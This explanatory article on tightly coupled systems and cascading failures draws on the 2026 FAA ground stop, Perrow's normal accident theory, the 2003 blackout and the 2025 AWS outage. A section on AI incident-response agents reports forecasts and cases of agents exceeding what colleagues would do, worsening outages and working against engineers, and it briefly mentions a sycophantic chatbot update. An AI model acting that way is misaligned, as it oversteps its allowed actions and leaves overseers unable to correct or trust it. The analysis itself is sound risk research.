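# Interconnected AI systems and how local decisions spread

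## What tight coupling between automated systems means

Automated systems are machines and programs that carry out a task with little human action at each step. Examples include the equipment that routes telephone calls, the software that matches orders on a stock exchange and the AI model behind a chatbot. Institutions increasingly link such systems by exchanging data, renting computing from the same suppliers, building on the same AI models and acting on one another's outputs. A repair, a setting or an update in one place can then change what happens far away, including what people there believe and decide. Coupling is the usual word for the strength of such a link. Much of the vocabulary comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who in the 1980s used it to explain accidents in nuclear plants and other high-risk industries.

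A failure in American air traffic control in late 2026 gives the basic terms something concrete to refer to.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control in three layers. Towers direct take-offs and landings, approach facilities guide aircraft near the airports, and 22 regional centres handle long-distance flight in between. To reach aircraft across its airspace, a regional centre needs remote radio sites and telecommunications lines to connect it to them, as Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026) explained in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*. The contractor L3Harris owns and operates that network and has been replacing its old copper wire with optical fibre.

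On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new router, a device that directs data through a network, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The contractor came back on 13 November, according to congressional testimony by the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, reported in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The technician did not know that the site's main fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring properly, and forced the change through. That set off what Bedford called a "firestorm" of signals over a backup copper line.

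The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). An ordinary web server would cope with that load, but it overwhelmed the FAA's older equipment. Radar feeds and radio became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres and then at several approach facilities. The FAA says it halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, while ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) puts the order at 3:54. Investigators found excess traffic at two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, though the FAA cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation.

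The failure was partial. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still talk to and track aircraft, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Life-saving, police and military flights continued. Crews also had backups that did not depend on the ground network. R. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told Bohrer and D'Innocenzio that pilots can talk to each other directly by radio, that onboard equipment shows them nearby aircraft, and that a tower without radio can signal with beams of light.

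By 2 December nobody had settled the root cause. Bedford gave a "bad installation" as the preliminary cause and traced it to the faulty fibre line (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). A day later the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that a misconfigured router had produced a "loop of data". ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) reported his explanation alongside Bedford's. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre had made worse. In response to the early suspicions, the router's maker said its device had "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Duffy's department has since asked its inspector general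 to investigate L3Harris (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026).

These accounts disagree more about who was to blame than about how the failure happened. A faulty line, a forced installation and a mismatch between routers could all have played a part, and everyone involved describes a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. Hanson noted that L3Harris has not said why the flood reached centres across the country, and its statement did not mention Amarillo. The FAA has switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 others. It also paused further installations from the same maker, and Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* found no public announcement by 2 December that they had resumed.

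The FAA attributes the instability to its old network, not its modernisation programme. This is only partly convincing, because although the old equipment failed, the job that set off the flood was part of the modernisation. The agency also had a budget to argue for. The administration's request to Congress rose from $30 billion days before the ground stop to $50 billion just after it.

### Coupling, complexity and cascades

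Coupling is the degree to which a change in one system forces a change in another. It is tight when there is little delay, slack or room for substitution between them. The regional centres and the ground network meet all three conditions fairly well. The old equipment had too little spare capacity for the burst of messages, and a centre had few other ways to reach its radio sites. The trouble also spread faster than officials could diagnose it. At 5 p.m., with departures already at a standstill, the homeland security secretary said the government was still looking for a cause.

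How tightly two systems are coupled depends on which systems and which effect are being considered. The same network was tightly coupled to departures but only loosely coupled to the safety of aircraft already in the air, because crews and controllers had substitutes for it.

Some of the coupling on 13 November came from a rule rather than a technical connection. Five regional centres are not in the FAA's count of those disrupted, yet a single order stopped departures at every airport in the country. The order widened the disruption for the sake of safety, probably because of how controllers hand over flights. Before a pilot changes frequency, the controller makes sure that the aircraft is on the next controller's screen. A flight from an unaffected region might therefore reach a disrupted one with nobody ready to take it.

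A system is interactively complex when its parts interact in many ways that operators did not plan and cannot readily see. A large system need not be complex in this sense. A warehouse with ten thousand identical shelves is large, but its manager can predict what will happen if a shelf breaks. At El Dorado, the technician could not see the fault in the fibre line, and the harm came through the backup line. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, described the result to Bohrer and D'Innocenzio as a rolling outage that can hit centres unpredictably.

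A cascade is a sequence in which each failure or decision helps to cause the next, so that the effect outgrows its trigger. Here, a forced installation led to a flood of messages, then to unstable equipment and gaps in radar and radio, and finally to a nationwide order and thousands of cancelled flights. The installation and the order were human decisions, which a purely technical account of a cascade would miss.

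Two months earlier, railway construction workers had accidentally cut a backup fibre line that served Newark airport in New Jersey. The airport lost radar contact with aircraft for a time, and the FAA cancelled hundreds of flights there. That cascade was also short, but it stayed within one airport. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, not just one of its members, stops working as it should. Only one member failed at Newark, whereas the national system stopped accepting departures on 13 November. The systemic risk in any given year is harder to estimate. NPR named a nationwide stop in January 2023 as the last one of similar scale, and two events in under four years give little basis for estimating a rate.

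### Four ways for a local choice to travel

A choice in one place can affect distant systems through dependence and load, feedback, common cause, or contagion. The differences matter in practice because a remedy for one mechanism may do nothing against another.

A failure in one system can spread to others through dependence or load. If the card terminals in a street of shops stop working, the shops cannot sell to anyone without cash, because they depend on the payment network. Their customers then walk to the nearest cash machine and empty it within the hour. Nothing was wrong with the machine, but it runs out under the extra load because it lacks the capacity to take over the payment network's work.

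Feedback occurs when a group of decision-makers reacts to the results of its own earlier decisions. For example, navigation apps detect a jam on the main road and send drivers down a side street. When the side street fills and traffic there slows, the apps send the next drivers back to the main road. Each piece of advice was sensible when the driver received it, and no component has broken.

Common-cause failure and contagion are easy to confuse because they can produce the same pattern of errors. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, model or input, with nothing passing between them. In contagion, an error, instruction or trait passes from one system to another through the content they exchange. Suppose that half a class gives the same wrong answer in a test. If the pupils all learned from a textbook with a misprint, the failure has a common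 cause. If one pupil got it wrong and the others copied, the error spread by contagion. Moving the desks apart would stop the copying but would not prevent the errors caused by the misprint.

The same failure can be classified differently depending on whether we consider one airport or all of them. In 2023, contract workers deleted critical files in the system that sends hazard notices to pilots and airports, and flights halted across the United States. Each airport had lost a service it depended on, but the disruption across all airports was a common-cause failure because it did not spread from one airport to another.

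The 2026 stop was mainly a load problem, because the number of messages disrupted the old equipment. In contagion, a single message can be enough if the receiving system accepts it as true or acts on it. Duffy's phrase "loop of data" suggests there may also have been feedback between the routers, but the public descriptions aren't detailed enough to tell. The FAA also guarded against a common cause during the repair by switching off a function on about 60 routers that had given no trouble, in case they shared the same weakness.

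### Effects on what people believe

The harm discussed so far has been a loss of service. A cognitive consequence is instead a change in what people, institutions or AI systems notice, believe, infer or decide. Specific cases are the best way to judge whether this distinction is sound.

An email outage mostly causes a loss of service. Messages wait, and people telephone instead. Their beliefs about the world stay mostly the same, though someone who gets no reply may conclude that a colleague is ignoring them. People also wondered whether a Microsoft outage was linked to the FAA's nationwide ground stop, because both happened in the same week. Officials saw no sign of a link, as Konkel (2026) reported in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*.

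A false radar picture both deprives a controller of a service and creates a false belief. If a screen shows an aircraft ten miles from its true position, the controller no longer has an accurate picture and will give instructions based on the wrong one. If the screen goes blank, the controller knows that something is missing and can fall back on other means. The FAA reported disturbed feeds on 13 November, not false positions, and officials who could see the gaps were able to stop departures. A plausible error would not have alerted them. So "as distinct from" in the definition has to mean that the two effects can occur separately, though they can also occur together.

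When a chatbot update changes the advice millions of people receive, the consequences are almost entirely cognitive, because every question still gets an answer on time. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering, a fault that a monitor counting failed requests would not have detected. Each user sees only their own conversation and has little to compare it with.

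The term is neutral. It also covers an accurate storm warning, which is issued to change what people believe and decide. Such a change is a concern when it is wrong, affects many people at once, or goes unnoticed.

Some cognitive consequences may arise without a fault or update. In *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience*, Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of computational intelligence at the Australian Catholic University, argues that AI has become "cognitive infrastructure", which many people turn to first to interpret what is going on. She describes three ways this could weaken judgement. People practise reasoning less when a machine does it for them, they check an answer less when it reads fluently, and the quick exchange of prompt and response may favour convergent thinking over exploration. The second bears most directly on coupling, because checking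 an answer adds the delay and slack that keep a link loose. The essay is a policy argument and does not measure how far any of this has gone. Shafiabady also holds that the effects depend on design and regulation and are not inevitable.

### Two senses of autonomy

Discussions of AI use the word "autonomy" for two different things. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, and people call it autonomous when it does so without human direction at each step. Institutional autonomy is an institution's ability to judge and operate by its own means when a connection fails or supplies misleading information.

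Giving an automated system more autonomy can leave the institution that uses it with less. A hospital that hands its scheduling to a highly autonomous agent, and then lets its schedulers go, has lost some autonomy of its own. Institutions can lose autonomy this way without AI. On 13 November pilots and controllers kept a good deal of institutional autonomy because they had rehearsed procedures and independent equipment. The FAA had much less over its network, since L3Harris ran the lines and had to be the one to block the two sites. When senators pressed Duffy on why the government had not supervised the contractor more closely, he testified that it had been "hard to get people with those skill sets", ABC News reported.

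Integration is the sharing of data, capacity, models or decisions between institutions, and AI adds new forms of it. If a retailer's agent places an order and a supplier's agent accepts it, the decisions of two firms are linked with no person in between. If a thousand firms screen job applicants with one model, they are also linked, though none of them set up the link and no contract between them records it. This second situation is called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes. Most figures for the spread of AI don't measure this reliance. Shafiabady cites a 2023 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, but this is a forecast of value and doesn't measure how many institutions rely on the same model.

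The news coverage of the ground stop includes a small example of such a link. Reporters and editors at *Newsweek* used the magazine's AI assistant, Martyn, to produce Hanson's article on the L3Harris statement. If an assistant in another newsroom summarised that article, any mistake in it could spread to the summary by contagion. If both assistants ran on the same model, they could misread the L3Harris statement in the same way even if neither newsroom had seen the other's work.

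## Whether accidents in tightly coupled systems are inevitable

Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however good their staff. He first made the case in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), two years after a reactor core partly melted at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, and developed it into a general theory in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). If he was right, better training and extra backups cannot make such systems safe, and the realistic choices are to redesign them, shrink them or do without them.

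### Perrow's argument

The argument starts from the observation that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment can all fail, as Perrow wrote in a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. Engineers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups, which usually cope well with a single failure. But in a complex system, two or more small failures occasionally combine in a way that no designer foresaw. The combination can get past the safeguards and confuse the operators, who tend to assume they are seeing a more familiar problem. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work out what is wrong. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from the structure of the system, not because it happens often.

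At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but the control room indicator read "closed" because it showed only the signal sent to the valve. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core. The operators saw pressure rising in another vessel and cut back the emergency cooling to keep that vessel from filling up, as they had been trained to do. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off. Perrow counted four failures, three of which had happened before, and thought the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. More than half the core melted, and Perrow believed all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in had not seen what was wrong.

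Perrow did not write his argument as a formula, but a simple one shows how the two properties work together. Operators can contain a failure only if

time to diagnose + time to respond < time for the failure to spread.

Failures in complex systems take longer to diagnose, and tight coupling leaves operators less time to do it. At Three Mile Island, the diagnosis took hours, but the steam generators in that type of reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other designs.

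Perrow sorted whole industries by these two properties. He called interactions "linear" when they follow expected and visible sequences.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: engineers can see what has failed but may be unable to stop the damage | Nuclear plant: small failures combine unexpectedly and spread fast |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: a fault is easy to locate, and the work can wait | University: surprises are common, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher |

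Perrow also claimed that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds parts that may interact with the rest of the system. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a clearer case at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

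Backups can also encourage people to take risks. The backup seal in the space shuttle Challenger's rocket joints reassured the managers who approved its fatal cold-weather launch. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the backup.

### Central control or local discretion

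Complexity and tight coupling require opposite styles of management. Operators need local discretion to handle unexpected interactions, because those closest to the interactions have the best chance of understanding them. But fast, rigid processes need central control, because they require an immediate response and only the people at the top of the organisation see the whole system. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both. He found that risky systems usually relied more on central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer anyway, and he saw no clear solution short of expensive redesign.

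According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralising it does the reverse.

Researchers at Berkeley thought they had found organisations that combined the two kinds of control. La Porte and Consolini (1991) drew on fieldwork in air traffic control, on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* recounts that all of these failed far less often than existing theory would predict. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations.

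Aircraft carriers were the most surprising case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that crews performed very well even though they were young and largely inexperienced and half the officers left each year. The hierarchy was steep on paper, but daily work was quite flexible. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, attributed such performance to the way people fit their actions to those of everyone else. If that is right, Perrow's dilemma is less severe, because people on the spot have some picture of the whole system. Later work in this school made it a principle that decisions should move to whoever has the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank.

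A much-cited example of local discretion is that even the lowest-ranking seaman on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues show that this case is unusual, because the seaman cannot order a landing and there is usually little traffic around a carrier, so stopping is almost always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local discretion therefore works best where people can act safely without knowing what everyone else is doing, which is already a form of loose coupling.

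The same objection applies to the Berkeley studies as a whole. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling, by keeping aircraft well apart and dividing the airspace into sectors with limited handovers. La Porte and Consolini also wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". If so, the systems were not complex in Perrow's sense. The studies are good evidence that organisation matters, but little evidence of what happens when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. Even the safety record is open to question, since Dulac and colleagues note that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

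### How well the theory holds up

Scott Sagan tested the two schools on a harder case, the American nuclear arsenal. His 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*, examined the arsenal's accidents and near misses and found high-reliability theory the weaker explanation, according to Perrow's encyclopedia article. Training was ineffective, and rivalry between groups often kept the military from learning from its mistakes. But no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues observe that the same near misses could show either extraordinary luck or a robust system. It is hard to tell which without knowing how close each one came to disaster.

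Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objected that the theory covers very few accidents and defines its terms too loosely to settle which ones. Perrow's own judgments support the first objection. He concluded that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger launch and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, questioned whether the theory fits even Three Mile Island, its original example. One reason for doubt is that operators at an Ohio plant had made the same mistake with the cooling in 1977, and engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had written memos urging a warning to other plants. The manufacturer sent the warning only after the Three Mile Island accident.

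The vagueness also makes the theory hard to test. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex and coupled some industries were from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* adds that a clean record never rules out a future accident, and that an analyst can draw the boundary of "the system" so that a given event does or does not count.

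The word "inevitable" is part of the trouble. If a system has a constant chance *p* of an accident each year, its chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows for any *p* above zero. Over a century, the chance is about 63% if *p* is 1%, but about 1% if *p* is 0.01%. A regulator would treat these two systems very differently, even though an accident is inevitable in both given unlimited time. The practical question is how far effort can reduce *p*. In 1981 Perrow expected about 16 more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the next 400 years of combined reactor operation, or one every 25 years of operation. His forecast is difficult to score because it counts near accidents.

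Evidence from different industries is mixed. Leveson and colleagues note that commercial aircraft fall in Perrow's most dangerous category yet have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining ranks fairly low on his chart and has always been dangerous. However, mines can be deadly for reasons unrelated to complexity. Leveson and colleagues also cite the high accident rates of chemical plants and refineries as a failure of the theory, because Perrow put manufacturing in the safest corner of his chart. This example is weaker, since the chart lists chemical plants separately, near nuclear ones. Perrow pointed to a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and, he said, supported the theory.

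Leveson and her colleagues argue instead that accidents happen because nothing adequately enforces the constraints that keep a system safe. This can happen without any part failing. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, its sensors produced a brief, expected burst of noise. The software treated the noise as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. A backup copy of the same software would have made the same mistake. Engineers have remedies besides backups, many of which make a system simpler. For instance, they can replace a hazardous material or fit an interlock that cuts the power whenever someone opens an access door. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which guards submarines against flooding, had gone 45 years without a loss due to hull failure when they wrote. But the programme protects against one narrow hazard and faces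 no commercial competition.

Perrow accepted that designers have choices. He thought most risky industries had become more linear or more loosely coupled over time, and he noted that Canadian reactors were reportedly safer than American ones but much less efficient. The real disagreement is about whether organisations will pay for slack when competitors don't and when outsiders bear much of the harm from an accident. His pessimism on this point is more convincing than his classification of industries, but it may still be overdone. When Leveson's team modelled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, rushing development shortened the schedule by less than 2% and badly harmed safety, while early attention to safety saved both time and money.

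Perrow also narrowed his theory after 1 January 2000, when many computers could not handle the new date. The failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He now thought the theory suited single, hard-wired systems such as a plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. Extensive repairs beforehand had helped, and the good result in 2000 is weak evidence of how tightly institutions are coupled today.

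### Which of Perrow's conditions AI changes

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Machine-learning models are opaque, so an operator may not recognise a near miss or know whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. Networked AI systems can also act too fast for a person to intervene. Monitors and automatic shut-offs add parts that can fail unnoticed, and people who trust these safeguards may take more risks. Ordinary software already fails in unexpected ways. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how eight F-22 fighter jets lost their navigation and some communications in 2007 when they crossed the international date line.

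Maas allowed for exceptions. For example, a court that uses an algorithm in sentencing works slowly enough for someone to catch an error, at least in principle. In the paper, Maas argued mostly by analogy with older technologies and gave no accident rates for AI.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged the AI of the time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems joined models together, though they expected that to change. As an example of growing complexity, they cited machine translation, which once worked in separate steps with a check at each one and now runs through a single model without those checks. They added two properties of AI to Perrow's scheme. It is easy to obtain, unlike a reactor, and it is incomplete, meaning it may work well in one setting and poorly in another. They also presented Chernobyl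 as a confirmation of Perrow's theory, although he had classed it as avoidable.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes people supervising networks of AI agents in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. An error can then grow as it passes from agent to agent and become hard to trace.

AI also makes it harder to copy the high-reliability organisations. Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that people and AI must together meet that standard wherever mistakes could be catastrophic. Bianchi and colleagues thought this unlikely because so many groups can now use AI. The carriers and control centres also had stable technology that their staff understood thoroughly, which few users of AI have.

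AI could, however, make diagnosis much faster. Before Three Mile Island, American utilities sent their regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, and the regulator had no workable way to analyse them. Perrow concluded that "loose coupling muffles warnings", but he also thought that connecting every plant and agency would overwhelm them all with signals. A language model could read every report and find the earlier accident in Ohio without those connections. It would still have to identify which report applied. The instruments at Three Mile Island were misleading, so a model that relied on them might have reached the wrong conclusion sooner.

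AI therefore tends to make systems more complex and failures spread faster, but it may also speed up diagnosis and response. It makes accidents easier to contain only if the time it saves in understanding a failure is greater than the time lost because the failure spreads faster.

### AI agents that respond to incidents

This trade-off can be seen in software companies, which keep engineers on call to repair failures at any hour. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, proposes that AI agents should respond first and page a human only when they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do this and thinks it will work in many cases. He cites Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, which implies that a controller must be more complex to handle a wider range of situations. An AI agent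 is, in principle, complex enough to handle a very wide range.

The same complexity worries Hochstein. An agent that handles incidents can only work if it has permission to change live systems without asking. He predicts that such an agent will one day meet an incident it cannot fix, try anyway and make things worse. The engineers who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done, and they may have to work against an agent that is still trying to fix it. Hochstein also points to recent security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would. He fears that more capable agents will be harder to predict.

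This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example of an agent making an outage worse while responding to it. But it points to a weakness in Tane's plan, which depends on the agent detecting when it can't handle a problem. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island did not page anyone in the first minutes because they thought they knew what the danger was.

Averages could easily hide the problem. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and its engineers spend an hour on each, 100 hours in total. Agents then fix 95 of them in five minutes each but complicate the other five, which now take ten hours each. The total falls to about 58 hours, so the average improves by more than 40%, but the worst incidents last ten times as long as before.

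Agents might ease Perrow's dilemma, since one agent can read the records of a whole system and act on the spot. A cautious way to begin, modeled on the seaman's power to abort a landing, is to let agents act alone only to return a system to a known safe state, for example by undoing the latest update. Even that is safe only if no other system has come to depend on the update. Engineers would also get less practice, because agents would handle the routine incidents. Ahmed and colleagues warn that people who delegate work to AI can lose the ability to step in when it fails, and Tane's plan would leave engineers with the hardest incidents.

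## Failures that spread through load and dependence

Physicists have built simple models of how failures spread through load and through dependence. These models help explain how a network can absorb several failures without visible harm and then collapse after one more.

### How overload spreads

Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai set out an influential model of overload in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002). Their network consists of nodes, such as power stations or servers, and the links between them. A node's load is the number of shortest routes between other nodes that run through it. Spare capacity costs money, so Motter and Lai assumed that designers give every node its normal load plus a fixed margin, α:

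capacity = normal load × (1 + α)

When a node fails, traffic takes new routes around it. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity then fails too, which shifts the traffic again. The cascade ends when every remaining node can carry its load.

Suppose ten identical servers share their traffic equally and each runs at 80% of capacity. The margin α is then 0.25, because 80% × 1.25 = 100%. If two servers fail, the other eight take over their work and run at exactly 100%. If three fail, each of the remaining seven needs 114% of its capacity. One of them gives out, the other six need 133%, and soon none are left. More generally, servers that share traffic equally survive the loss of a fraction *f* of their number only if

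1 / (1 − *f*) ≤ 1 + α, or *f* ≤ α / (1 + α),

which is 20% here. Customers notice nothing while two servers are down, so a good record with one or two failures gives little idea of what a third would do.

Equal sharing is the most favourable case. If all of a failed server's traffic goes to a single neighbour, that neighbour's load rises to 160% of its capacity, and one failure is enough to start the cascade. Motter and Lai found that removing one node did little harm in networks where all nodes carried similar loads. Where a few nodes carried much of the traffic, as in power grids and the internet, disabling a single heavily loaded node could break up a large part of the network, although losing a random node rarely did.

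The model has no operators and no way to refuse work. In the example, the seven remaining servers could keep running if they turned away one request in eight.

### When two networks depend on each other

Overload can destroy a network from within. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied what happens when two networks depend on each other, as when power stations rely on communications for control and communications equipment relies on electricity. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe a possible future example in which AI systems control the water supply that cools the data centres running AI.

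In the model, each node in one network is paired with a node in the other, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Damage to the power grid therefore stops some communications nodes. Their loss cuts off other parts of the communications network, which stop as well. The power stations that relied on those parts then fail, and the grid breaks up further.

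The mathematics is short for large random networks. Let *p* be the share of nodes left after the initial damage, *k* the average number of links per node before it, and *P* the share of all original nodes still working at the end. The chance that a node has at least one link to the working part of its network is 1 − e^(−*kP*). For one network alone,

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)).

With two networks, a node and its partner must each have such a link, so the chance appears twice:

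*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

A single network collapses when *p* falls to 1/*k*, and the pair collapses when *p* falls to about 2.455/*k*. With an average of four links per node (*k* = 4), these thresholds are 25% and about 61%. Solving the equations for several levels of damage shows that the two cases approach collapse differently.

| Nodes left after the initial damage | Still working at the end: one network | Still working at the end: two dependent networks |
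|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

As the initial damage increases, the single network shrinks gradually to nothing, while the dependent pair collapses suddenly. More than a third of the pair's nodes still work when 62% survive the initial damage, but none do when 61% survive. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which help one network withstand random failures, make a dependent pair more fragile, because a hub can depend on a poorly connected node that fails early.

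These results rest on strong assumptions. Links and partners are random, so geography plays no part. Every node needs exactly one partner and has no substitute for it, such as a backup generator. A fragment cut off from the main body fails at once, whereas a real town with its own power station might still have electricity. The assumptions also exclude any repairs.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) let only some of the nodes depend on the other network. The pair then withstood more damage, and below a certain level of dependence the networks declined gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. Bashan and colleagues (2013) arranged the nodes in a grid with links only between neighbours, as a rough stand-in for geography, and found that any amount of dependence, however small, could produce a sudden collapse.

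Korkali and colleagues (2017) questioned this approach, replacing the rule about connected fragments with a model of how electricity flows and including communications that help operators control the grid. In all but the most extreme case, closer ties between the two networks made the system less vulnerable. The earlier model is therefore more useful as a warning that a system that performs steadily under damage may still fail abruptly. Its 61% figure is not a forecast for any real infrastructure.

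### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost a generating unit near Cleveland at 13:31. The area then had to import more electricity over its transmission lines. At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. General Electric, which made the software, later traced the fault to two processes that had accessed the same data at once. The operators' screens did not show that the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy. When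 a neighbouring utility telephoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operators had no alarm to confirm it.

Three of FirstEnergy's main lines then failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Power lines sag as they heat up, and each of these touched a tree that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to overload and disconnect.

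A regional coordinator was also supposed to be monitoring the grid. Soon after noon, one of its analysts turned off its automatic grid model runs to correct an error and forgot to turn them back on. Missing data caused further problems later, and the coordinator had no reliable view of the grid's condition for most of the afternoon.

At 16:05:57 a heavily loaded line called Sammis–Star disconnected without touching anything. A relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, had measured high current and low voltage, which usually indicate a distant short circuit but here came from overload. Power surged along other routes, and relays across the region began to disconnect lines and generators. Within five minutes the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, and by 16:12 it had broken into several electrical islands. More than 500 generating units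 shut down.

The spread of overload fits Motter and Lai's model, but trees had reduced the lines' real capacity below their ratings. The three main lines were carrying about 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load when they failed. The first line's rating allowed about 127% more load than it was carrying.

The operators' inaccurate view of the grid contributed as much to the blackout as the lack of spare capacity. After the alarms failed, the operators had nearly two hours to diagnose the trouble and respond before the Sammis–Star line disconnected, but they did not know they needed to act. Once relays began disconnecting lines automatically, nobody could have acted in time.

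### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organisations from groups of data centres called regions. An AWS outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system, the internet's address book. DynamoDB's addresses change so often that AWS uses automation to update them, as it explains in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

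A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for where each address should send traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations, so that updates can continue if one fails. Each copy first checks that its plan is newer than the one in use, and then works through the addresses one by one. Shortly before midnight Pacific time, two copies came into conflict:

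1. One Enactor made its check and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its old one.
4. The fast Enactor started its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the one that had just come back into use.

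The main address no longer led to any server, and the deletion left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair. AWS had added the extra Enactors for reliability, so the case fits Perrow's claim that safety devices create new interactions.

Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the address by 2:25 a.m. But the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after they fixed its original cause. Most of the outage came from how other systems reacted to the failure and then to the recovery.

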